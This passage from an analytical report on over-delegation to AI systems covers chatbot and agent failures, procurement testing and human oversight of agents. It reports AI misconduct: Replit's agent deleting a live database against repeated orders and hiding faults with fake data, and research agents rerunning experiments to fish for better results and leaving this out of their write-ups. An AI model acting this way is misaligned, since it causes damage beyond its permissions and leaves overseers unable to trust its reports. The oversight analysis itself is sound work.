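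The airline's earlier behaviour suggests the opposite, because it treated the chatbot as a company would treat a faulty web page. When Moffatt complained in February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have chosen from prepared replies, as many chatbots did at the time. Whatever the technology, poor testing is enough to explain the failure, because someone who compared the chatbot's answer on bereavement fares with the airline's policy would have found the contradiction in minutes.

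People can also fail to correct such a mistake. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and asked a human representative how large the discount would be. According to Rivers, there is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether customers could apply for it after travelling.

The ruling does not even show that Air Canada over-delegated, because one wrong answer is little evidence of its chatbot's error rate. If each chatbot conversation cost the airline C$5 less than a phone call, the savings would cover one more C$812 mistake than staff would make in every 162 conversations. Most customers who lose money this way never go to a tribunal, so the airline would usually lose less than they do. A chatbot can therefore be profitable for the firm while serving customers badly.

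Ars Technica reported in February 2024 that the chatbot no longer seemed to be available on Air Canada's website. The case fits poor testing as the cause much better than it fits the airline seeing the chatbot as humanlike.

### Replit's deleted database

The best case for the humanlikeness thesis is Replit's coding agent, which builds software for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, spent several days building an application with the agent and posted about his progress. He had told it not to make further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

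Lemkin had good evidence by then that the agent was unreliable. According to *The Register*, he had already complained that it covered up faults by producing fake data and false reports. He said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something it then did. After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that the data was impossible to restore. Lemkin restored the data anyway, so the lasting damage was small.

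Lemkin managed the agent partly as he would a person. He gave it orders, repeated them more forcefully when they failed, and asked it to explain its actions. An employee told to change nothing will nearly always understand and obey, but an agent with permission to delete a database may delete it even when told not to. The agent's explanation was also unreliable, because a language model can give a convincing account of why it did something, or of what is now possible, without having checked.

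But even an employee who had ignored the same order several times would probably lose access to the live database, so consistently treating the agent as an employee might have prevented the accident. Lemkin also had few alternatives because, as he complained at the time, Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze on changes.

The company's response supports this explanation. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating the development database from the live one and working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin's data no matter how human the agent seemed to him.

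In terms of the threshold rule, Replit limited the damage a failure could do instead of raising the agent's success rate. An agent too unreliable for live data can be good enough for a separate development database. Lemkin kept building software with Replit, and the company raised $250 million two months after the incident.

Humanlikeness and poor safeguards explain this case about equally well. It is also the least informative case about large firms, since one person was trying out a product and could act on his own impressions without going through a purchasing department, security team or pilot project.

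### The limits of case evidence

The five cases differ most in how the people in charge described the system and in what else could explain the failure:

| Case | Description of the system | Explanation without humanlikeness | Fit with the humanlikeness thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | A source of price estimates | Pursuit of growth, prices harder to forecast than expected | Counts against it as a general explanation |
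| Commonwealth Bank | Automation of simple queries | Cost-cutting, wrong forecast of calls | Counts against it |
| Klarna | The work of 700 agents | Cost-cutting, reliance on averages | Possible, but cost fits at least as well |
| Air Canada | One of its "agents, servants, or representatives", but only in its legal defence | Nobody checked the answer against the policy | Weak |
| Replit | Something to instruct and question like an employee | No barrier between the agent and live data | Fits about as well as the rival explanation |

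Five cases cannot show how common any of these causes is, because journalists and researchers hear mainly about failures that make good stories. Suppose that 800 firms use humanlike systems and 200 use plain ones, and that 10 percent of each kind of system fail, which makes 80 humanlike failures and 20 plain ones. If newspapers report a quarter of the humanlike failures but a tenth of the plain ones, because a chatbot that apologises makes a better story than a bad forecast, readers will see 20 stories about humanlike systems and 2 about plain ones. Humanlike systems will then look far more dangerous, even though both kinds fail at the same rate.

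Successful deployments are also missing from this evidence. A firm that was right to delegate will still have some failures through bad luck, and someone who saw only those failures could not tell it from a firm that had delegated too much. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both extended their use of AI after their public setbacks, which suggests they thought they had relied on it too much, not that they were wrong to use it at all.

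Executives' public statements are unreliable both before and after a failure. Beforehand, a company may compare its AI to employees because this impresses investors. Afterwards, it has reason to give the least embarrassing explanation. A chief executive can admit to having cared too much about cost and still sound businesslike, but would find it much harder to admit to having overestimated a chatbot because it was fluent. None of these companies blamed humanlikeness, but this is therefore only weak evidence that it wasn't a cause.

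Cost pressure may be enough to explain why Klarna automated too much, but it may also have made managers more willing to believe in a system that talks like a competent agent. Documents written before the decision would be better evidence than any later statement, especially if they showed whether managers had seen success rates for each type of task or only an overall average and a good demonstration.

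## How firms test and buy AI systems

A firm buying an AI system hears a sales pitch, watches a demonstration, compares the price with what it pays its staff, runs a pilot project and signs a contract. Seeing the system as humanlike could mislead the firm at every stage. A pitch for a "digital employee" suggests that the product can do a whole job. In a demonstration, buyers see a few successes and may generalise from them as they would with a person. The price looks low next to a salary. During a pilot, staff who see the system as a teammate may check its work too lightly to find its errors. And a firm that thinks of the purchase as hiring may leave out of the contract terms it would demand for other software, such as a maximum error rate.

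### AI sold as staff

Large vendors market AI in the terms used for employees. Wiles and colleagues quote Microsoft, which in 2024 marketed "autonomous agents" as a way to "scale your team". Amazon Connect, Amazon's call-centre service, promised "intelligent teammates" in 2025 and rejected the idea of AI "as a tool". Companies also describe the agents they use themselves this way, as when BNY Mellon talks of "digital employees".

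Some AI products come with a name and a job title. In *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way*, Franklin (2024) mentions an engineer called Devin, a lawyer called Harvey, a service agent called Einstein and a sales agent called Piper. A job title implies broader abilities than a list of tasks does, and these are harder to test. A firm can measure how often a system drafts a correct reply to a refund request, but a service agent's job also includes calming angry customers and noticing when a policy makes no sense.

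Lattice sells software for managing staff. On 9 July 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, announced that it would be the first company to give "digital workers" official employee records. At customer firms, they would be onboarded, trained and given goals, performance measures, access to the systems they needed and a manager, just as "any person would be." A product picture showed the digital worker Piper on an organisation chart. Lattice dropped the plan three days later, after what Fortune (2024) called a surge of online pushback.

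Parts of the plan would have made sense for any software agent, since a firm should know which systems an agent can access and who is responsible for it. But a company that sells software for managing employee records also benefits if its customers count software as employees. The reversal shows that humanlike marketing can put people off, although the online critics may not have been the managers who buy such products.

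Franklin also reported that over half of the human-resources leaders Lattice asked were already planning to "hire" digital workers. Lattice is a vendor, and it polled its own online community. Franklin gave the size of that community, more than 22,000 people, but not the number who answered. Someone planning to buy an ordinary chatbot could also have said yes.

The closest experiments suggest that giving an AI system a persona has at most a small effect on whether firms buy it. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, people chose the product with the humanlike description only 51 percent of the time. The managers whom Wiles and colleagues tested were no more willing to spend money on an AI employee than on an AI tool. But the choices in both experiments were hypothetical, whereas a real buyer hears a pitch, negotiates a price and has to justify the decision to colleagues.

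### Two sellers who promised a substitute for people

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has taken action against two companies that sold AI as a replacement for people. DoNotPay advertised a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company promised "ironclad" contracts and demand letters, and claimed that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations and save the owner hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees. Its website also carried a quotation that compared the robot favourably with human lawyers, credited to the *Los Angeles Times* but written by a high-school student for a youth blog that the newspaper hosts.

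The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and never hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The complaint, quoted by Techdirt, also alleged that nobody had trained the underlying technology on a comprehensive and current body of law.

DoNotPay settled with the FTC under a final order that the commissioners approved in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from claiming, without good evidence, that a product performs like a lawyer or any other professional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for compulsory audits before and after deployment. The FTC (2025) declined because the order already required the company to have reliable evidence before making claims about performance. The company doesn't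 have to publish that evidence, so a careful buyer still has to ask for it.

The commissioners' complaint was about the lack of evidence, not the comparison with a lawyer as such. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, he doubted that protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public.

The second case is closer to a firm's purchase because Air AI sold to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC sued the company in August 2025, alleging that it had advertised its "conversational AI" as able to replace human customer-service representatives and, combined with its other services, earn buyers large sums. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* dates the settlement to 24 March 2026. In its account of the settlement, the FTC accuses Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services performed and of making false promises about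 earnings and refunds. Unlike in the DoNotPay case, the FTC does not mention a lack of testing.

The proposed order, which needed a federal judge's approval, bans Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities. It sets a judgment of $18 million, but the owners have to pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest. A firm that skips testing and counts on compensation may therefore get almost nothing back.

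Both companies marketed their products by comparing them to people, but neither case shows that the comparison persuaded anyone. Air AI's customers may have cared much more about the promised income and the refund guarantee. DoNotPay sold mainly to consumers, who have no purchasing department to question a claim.

### The comparison with a salary

Calling a product an employee encourages the buyer to compare its price with a salary, but that comparison leaves out the cost of errors. In the invented example from the first section, the salary comparison shows a saving of 5 per task, but a firm whose system succeeds 90 percent of the time loses 4 per task once errors are counted.

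The comparison also assumes that the system does the whole job. Suppose a support worker costs $60,000 a year, a "digital support agent" costs $15,000, and the agent can do 60 percent of the worker's tasks. The firm appears to save $45,000, but the agent frees only $36,000 worth of the worker's time. That leaves $21,000 after paying for the agent, and the firm gains that much only if it has other useful work for the worker. Buyers could make the same mistake with ordinary software, but few would compare the price of a spreadsheet program with an accountant's salary.

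### What a demonstration can prove

A live demonstration proves that a system can do something, but a firm needs to know how often it does. Suppose the system fails at a share e of the firm's tasks, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − e)^n. To find the highest error rate compatible with a flawless run at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

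(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 tasks, e is 0.139. If the true error rate were higher than about 14 percent, a system would complete all 20 tasks correctly less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but 20 tasks are too few to show that. When a system makes no errors, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do during a sales meeting.

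| Flawless tasks | Highest compatible error rate | Chance that a system failing one task in ten would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 49 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 299 | 1% | Practically zero |

In the invented example, the delegation threshold is a 94 percent success rate, so the firm would need 49 flawless tasks to be confident that the system exceeds it. If a failure costs 990 instead of 90, the threshold rises to 97.6 percent and the firm would need 124 flawless tasks.

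A firm shouldn't insist on a flawless run, though, because that would often rule out good systems. In this example, a system that succeeds on 97 percent of tasks is well worth buying, but it would complete 49 tasks without a failure only 22 percent of the time. If the firm tests the system on 200 tasks instead, it can accept up to six failures and still be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 6 percent. The same system would pass this test about 61 percent of the time.

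The calculation assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the firm's real work. A vendor who chooses the tasks will naturally choose ones the system does well, and then even 300 successes are weak evidence of how it handles the rest. Testing it on twenty almost identical invoices is also closer to one test than to twenty. If complaints make up a tenth of the firm's work, even a random sample of 20 tasks has a 12 percent chance of containing none, so a firm that wants to delegate complaints should test a separate sample of them.

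A firm that compares several vendors may also choose one because it was lucky in its demonstration. Suppose five vendors each offer a system that fails one task in ten, and each demonstrates it on 20 random tasks. The chance that at least one system makes no mistakes is 48 percent, even though all five are equally reliable. The firm should test the winner again on new tasks before signing.

Buyers can make all of these errors with products that don't seem humanlike, since people draw strong conclusions from small samples of all kinds. But seeing an AI system as a person could make the errors worse, because the buyer may think five impressive tasks are enough to judge it by.

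### Pilots that miss the errors

A pilot tests the system on the firm's own tasks instead of the vendor's, but somebody still has to notice when the system fails. In the ALEX-3 experiment, managers found only about 41 percent of the errors in the documents. If a pilot's reviewers catch the same share of failed tasks, the firm will record a success rate of about 96 percent for a system that succeeds only 90 percent of the time. Because 96 percent is above the 94 percent threshold, the firm will buy a system that loses money.

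Presenting the system as an employee would change its measured failure rate only slightly. If reviewers did as well as the managers in firms that list AI agents, the same system would appear to fail at 3.7 percent of tasks when presented as a tool and 3 percent when presented as ALEX-3. Both figures are far too low, mostly because reviewers miss many errors however the system is presented. A firm can estimate how much its reviewers miss by adding tasks with known errors to the pilot and counting how many they find.

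### What US agencies must test

The rules that US federal agencies must follow when buying AI address several of these problems. Vought (2025) set them out in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, but not to intelligence agencies or national-security systems.

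Vought tells agencies to seek demonstrations under conditions close to those in which they will use the system, including on their own networks. When agencies compare proposals, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must allow regular monitoring, for example every quarter. For any independent evaluation, agencies must use test data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to this data, which should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use.

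This prevents the vendor from choosing easy tasks or tuning the product to the test. Vought also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to restore the old one if the new one falls short. Employment contracts don't need such a term, which is one reason a firm that thinks of buying AI as hiring might leave it out.

Vought's rules do not set a minimum number of test tasks or require graders to work without knowing the product's name. They also exempt common commercial products in which AI is only one feature, such as a word processor that suggests text. An assistant included in software an agency already uses could therefore avoid the test that a separately purchased "digital employee" would face.

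A newer contract clause, adopted in autumn 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, is broader in this respect. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI. The government may run automated assessments of a language model's truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must report any change that makes performance materially worse within seven days.

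A fast system can make many errors in seven days. If an agency gives a system 1,000 tasks a day and an update lowers its success rate from 97 to 90 percent, the system could make 490 additional errors before the contractor has to tell anyone. The clause is also mainly about safeguarding government data, which the law firm Wiley Rein describes as its aim in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking is still to follow.

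Governments also have trouble testing products other than AI before they buy them. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, published a draft of its *Testing and Evaluation Guide* for commercial products such as airport security scanners. Jamison (2026) writes in *GAO Releases Draft Guide on COTS Testing & Evaluation* that the guide should help agencies plan tests, run them and evaluate the results.

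Rules of this kind show what the government thinks buyers should do, but they are weaker evidence of what buyers actually do. The phrase "where practicable" makes it easy for a hurried official to do less. Private firms do not have to follow the rules, and the surveys of executives discussed earlier measure adoption, job cuts and productivity, not how many tasks a firm tested before buying a system. A company may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, or it may have bought the system after one good demonstration.

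### A purchase test without the persona

A firm worried that a humanlike product will sway its judgment can design a test in which the product's name, voice and job title play no part. It should divide the work into types of task and calculate a delegation threshold for each before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a manager who likes the product can decide afterwards that errors matter little. The firm then draws recent tasks at random within each type and keeps them from the vendor, as Vought requires. Public benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index cannot replace this step, because they use other people's work.

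Next, some of the firm's staff do the same tasks in their usual working conditions, and the firm records their success rate and the time they take. Without this baseline, the firm may compare the system with an employee who never makes mistakes, and reject a system it should buy. It may also underestimate its staff and delegate work that they do better than the system.

Someone who will not grade the work then removes names, greetings and other signs of the author, puts all the answers into the same format and shuffles them so the graders can't easily tell which came from AI. The writing style may still give it away, so the firm should ask the graders to guess and see whether they do better than chance. For an AI agent, the graders should check what changed in the test environment, such as the customer's record or the amount refunded, and ignore the agent's own report of what it did.

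Blind grading hides the AI's persona but not its fluency, which is part of the answer itself. A grader who doesn't know that a machine wrote a reply can still miss a wrong refund amount because the reply is well written. Firms should therefore give graders the correct answer when a task has one.

Such a test can be expensive when the decision is close. Suppose the staff and the system each do 300 tasks, and the staff succeed at 98 percent and the system at 95 percent. The measured difference is 3 points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 6. In the invented example, the firm should delegate if the true difference is less than 4 points, so this result doesn't show whether it should. If the true difference is 3 points, the firm would need roughly 1,800 tasks from each to be confident that it is below 4.

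That much certainty may not be worth paying for. Close to the threshold, a wrong decision loses the firm little per task, since a difference of 5 points instead of 4 loses it only 1 point. The test is most valuable for catching a system that succeeds 90 percent of the time when the firm expected 96 percent, and 300 tasks are enough for that.

A large buyer could also use the procedure to test whether humanlikeness affects its purchases. It would show the same system to many purchasing teams, describing it to half of them as a named digital employee and to the other half as software. It would then record which teams approved the system and how much work they proposed to give it. Since the system and its blind test scores would be the same for every team, any systematic difference between the two groups would come from the presentation.

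## What this means for overseeing AI agents

A firm that tests an AI agent before buying it learns roughly how often the agent fails. Once the agent is at work, someone still has to catch its failures before they affect a customer or a bank account. Studies of agent supervision suggest that people miss errors mostly because they have too many actions to check and see no sign that anything is wrong. Making the agent seem less human may therefore not solve much of the problem.

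### What changes when AI acts

An AI system that only gives advice relies on a person to act on it, but an AI agent can act before anyone looks. One person may therefore be responsible for far more actions than they could take themselves. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, someone reviewing them for eight hours straight has about 29 seconds for each.

Errors can also build up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will complete ten steps without an error 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 percent of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but the ones they miss can lead to more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it, from a cascade, in which one error causes several later ones. Even after a firm restores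 deleted records from a backup, some damage may remain, such as emails the agent has already sent.

Many firms limit these risks by stopping the agent often. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, of which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent stops reduce the time agents save, so firms have a reason to stop them less often as they improve.

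Supervisors also see less of an agent's work than they do of advice, which they can read in full. The work may be spread over dozens of files, messages and database entries, and supervisors often read only the agent's summary.

### How people supervise agents in practice

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

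*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text republished by The Greek Courier, describes the change as "a steady accumulation of trust". But it adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session. An interruption rate does not show what share of the errors people caught, because nobody knows how many there were.

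Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* highlights that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't by itself show that people approve requests without reading them, because careful reviewers would also approve 93 percent if 7 percent of the requests were bad. To judge the reviewers, we need to know which requests they should have refused.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, fixed this in advance. In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants controlled the agent in one of three ways:

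| How participants gave permission | Average number of requests | Out-of-scope requests approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who decided on every action took about eight seconds per action. If only one request in fifty had been out of scope, they would have approved 93 percent of all requests, the same share that Claude Code's users approve, while letting through 40 percent of the out-of-scope ones. A high approval rate can therefore occur with either good or poor supervision.

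*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports that people often want an agent to do much of a task while they keep oversight or the final say. Yan's participants had the final say but approved most of what the agent asked. The rules in that study were supposed to settle decisions in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

These results may exaggerate the danger. Nothing real was at stake, and some of the out-of-scope actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. Excluding that request, people who decided on every action approved 32 percent of the out-of-scope ones. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, which weakens the comparison between groups.

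Professionals have trouble supervising agents too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, some because a session could otherwise bring hundreds of requests. In 31 cases, the request contained too little information. It might show a command to run a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files.

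People may also approve requests out of habit or tiredness, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, or because they need to get on with their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leaves this for future studies to test.

### Errors that leave no trace

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed how people check finished work. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic check fail in two others, and contained a silent error that the check missed in the remaining two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

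Participants readily noticed errors when a check failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 errors (39 percent) that no check flagged. That is close to the 41 percent of errors that managers found in the ALEX-3 experiment, although the tasks had little in common. When participants missed an error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. People with more programming skill found more errors, but those who reported more experience with AI agents did no better.

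A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Neither Yan nor Dissanayake and colleagues varied how human the agent seemed, so humanlikeness may be part of why people missed errors. But a failed check was enough to make people notice an error, and a firm can add such checks without changing how the agent presents itself.

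### Why an agent's report is weak evidence

A manager who cannot check everything may rely on an AI agent's own account of its work. This is often reasonable with employees, who usually have to understand a job to describe it well and have reason to admit problems. But a language model can write an equally fluent account of its work when the work has failed.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI, a research group, asked two AI agents to invent a new method for training language models. Both agents struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that scored higher. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, left its own out of its write-up.

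Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were. Owen and Bye say these descriptions "weren't directly untrue", which made them harder to catch than a plain lie. The researchers had to check every result themselves. This was one very difficult research task, so it does not show how often agents mislead people about invoices or refund requests.

Newer models can be less forthcoming than older ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models performed about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, according to the summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

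A manager learns little from an agent's reports if the agent rarely reports its failures. Suppose an employee and an agent each fail at 5 percent of tasks and never report a failure when the work is fine. If the employee reports four out of five failures, only about 1 percent of the tasks reported as successful have really failed. If the agent reports one in ten, the figure is about 4.5 percent, barely below the 5 percent the manager would have expected without reading the report.

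Seeing the agent as humanlike could do harm here, because a manager who reads its report as if a colleague had written it will treat the 4.5 percent like 1 percent and may see no need to look at the work. None of the experiments on names and personas tested this, and giving the agent a neutral name would not make its report any less fluent.

### Volume and framing

The next example uses invented figures to compare the effect of presenting an agent as an employee with the effect of giving it more work. An agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 percent of them wrong, and reviewers catch 45 percent of the errors. In the second row, the catch rate falls by 7 percentage points, about as much as it did in the ALEX-3 experiment among managers whose firms list AI agents on a chart.

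| Situation | Errors made | Share caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions, agent presented as a tool | 50 | 45% | 27.5 |
| 1,000 actions, agent presented as an employee | 50 | 38% | 31 |
| 2,000 actions, same catch rate | 100 | 45% | 55 |
| 2,000 actions, reviewers have time for only half | 100 | 22.5% | 77.5 |

The framing lets 3.5 more errors through, while doubling the volume at the original catch rate lets 27.5 more through. A 13 percent increase in volume would let through as many extra errors as the framing does. A firm that gives its agents neutral names but doubles their work can therefore miss far more errors than before.

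Unlike framing, however, higher volume has benefits. In the third row, the firm gets twice as much work done, and the share of actions with an uncaught error stays at 2.75 percent. If delegating was worthwhile at 1,000 actions, it is still worthwhile at 2,000. The fourth row is more worrying because the share rises to almost 3.9 percent, which could turn a good decision to delegate into over-delegation. A firm that gives an agent more work should therefore check whether its reviewers can still keep up.

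### Reviewing results and planting errors

The best-supported response is to check what the agent did and ignore what it reported. For refunds, the firm can automatically compare each payment with the original order and flag any that exceed the order price. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study noticed errors much more reliably when a check failed, and automatic comparisons expose more errors this way without reviewers having to concentrate harder.

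Automatic checks can also create false confidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct. A test can reveal only the errors it checks for, so a person should also read a random sample of the work that passes, and the agent should not write all the tests for its own work.

Firms can plant errors to judge a pilot, and can keep planting them once the agent is at work to check how closely reviewers read. Airports do this with X-ray scanners that occasionally add the image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that showing people what they missed also helps them improve. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent errors in the first three tasks, and 51 percent after they saw how those solutions had done. Practice may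 also have helped, since everyone saw their results and there was no comparison group.

Planted errors are better at revealing a large drop in reviewers' vigilance than a small one. If reviewers find 45 percent of 50 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 31 to 59 percent. To reliably detect a fall from 45 to 38 percent, a firm would need nearly 800 planted errors before the change and as many after it. The firm also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed before the work reaches a customer.

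### Authority that depends on measured reliability

A firm should base an agent's authority on its measured success rate, although Claude Code's users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience with it. An agent could start by drafting refunds for approval, issue small ones alone once its success rate clears the delegation threshold, and lose that power if an update makes the agent perform worse.

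A firm should measure an agent together with the people who review its work, because agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the systems to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A firm that compared only their accuracy would have missed that the first system needed about a third more review.

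*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting an agent take low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding others. Yan's results show the risk of requiring approval for actions that should be forbidden. The agent never needed anyone's bank records or private messages for its task, yet only 10 of the 35 people who set rules chose "never" for private information. The 23 who chose "ask" later approved 70 percent of the requests for it. If an agent doesn't need some kind of access, the firm should block that access instead of relying on someone to refuse each request.

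*From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends letting people undo an agent's actions, so that they don't have to catch every problem beforehand. Being able to undo actions can change which work is safe to delegate, as in the Replit case. In the invented example from the first section, a failure costs 90, and the agent must succeed 94 percent of the time to be worth using. If backups and a delay before payment reduce that cost to 10, the threshold falls to 78 percent, and an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time is worth using.

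### Neutral labels

Calling an agent "refund software" instead of giving it a human name and a place among the staff takes almost no effort. The main evidence for doing so is the weaker checking in the ALEX-3 experiment, which appeared only in firms that list agents and may be due to chance. Weak evidence is enough to justify such an easy change. Firms should still keep a list of their agents, with each one's powers and the person responsible for it, but this list need not be the organisation chart.

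Neutral labels would be a poor substitute for the other measures. They do not reduce the number of actions or make silent errors visible.

### A named person and the moral crumple zone

Firms can also make a named person accountable for each agent. The accountability experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggests this could reduce automation bias. Having a named owner also stops managers from excusing a mistake by blaming the technology, which some in firms with AI agents seem ready to do.

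In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

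Reviewers of AI agents can easily be held responsible for errors they don't have time to catch. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. At the slower pace, 1,000 coding tasks would take 180 hours. If a firm expects one person to approve that many in a day, that person cannot provide real oversight. Stricter punishment would not help, because the reviewer does not have time to do better.

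Elish's argument still allows for accountability, since somebody made the decisions that led to the failure. The person accountable for an agent should be able to stop it, restrict what it can do and refuse to let it take on more work than the reviewers can check. That person is usually a manager. A reviewer should answer only for the care they took in the time they had. A manager who has to answer for the agent's failures has a reason not to overload the reviewers.

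### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

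The EU has postponed these obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Many of the agents firms use today, including most that write software or answer customers' questions, are not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 will not cover them.

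Awareness is also a modest requirement. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most silent errors after being warned that the checks were incomplete. The Act does not limit how many actions one person may oversee or set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Its requirements for authority and support could still protect reviewers from becoming moral crumple zones, if regulators interpret support to include enough time to do the job.
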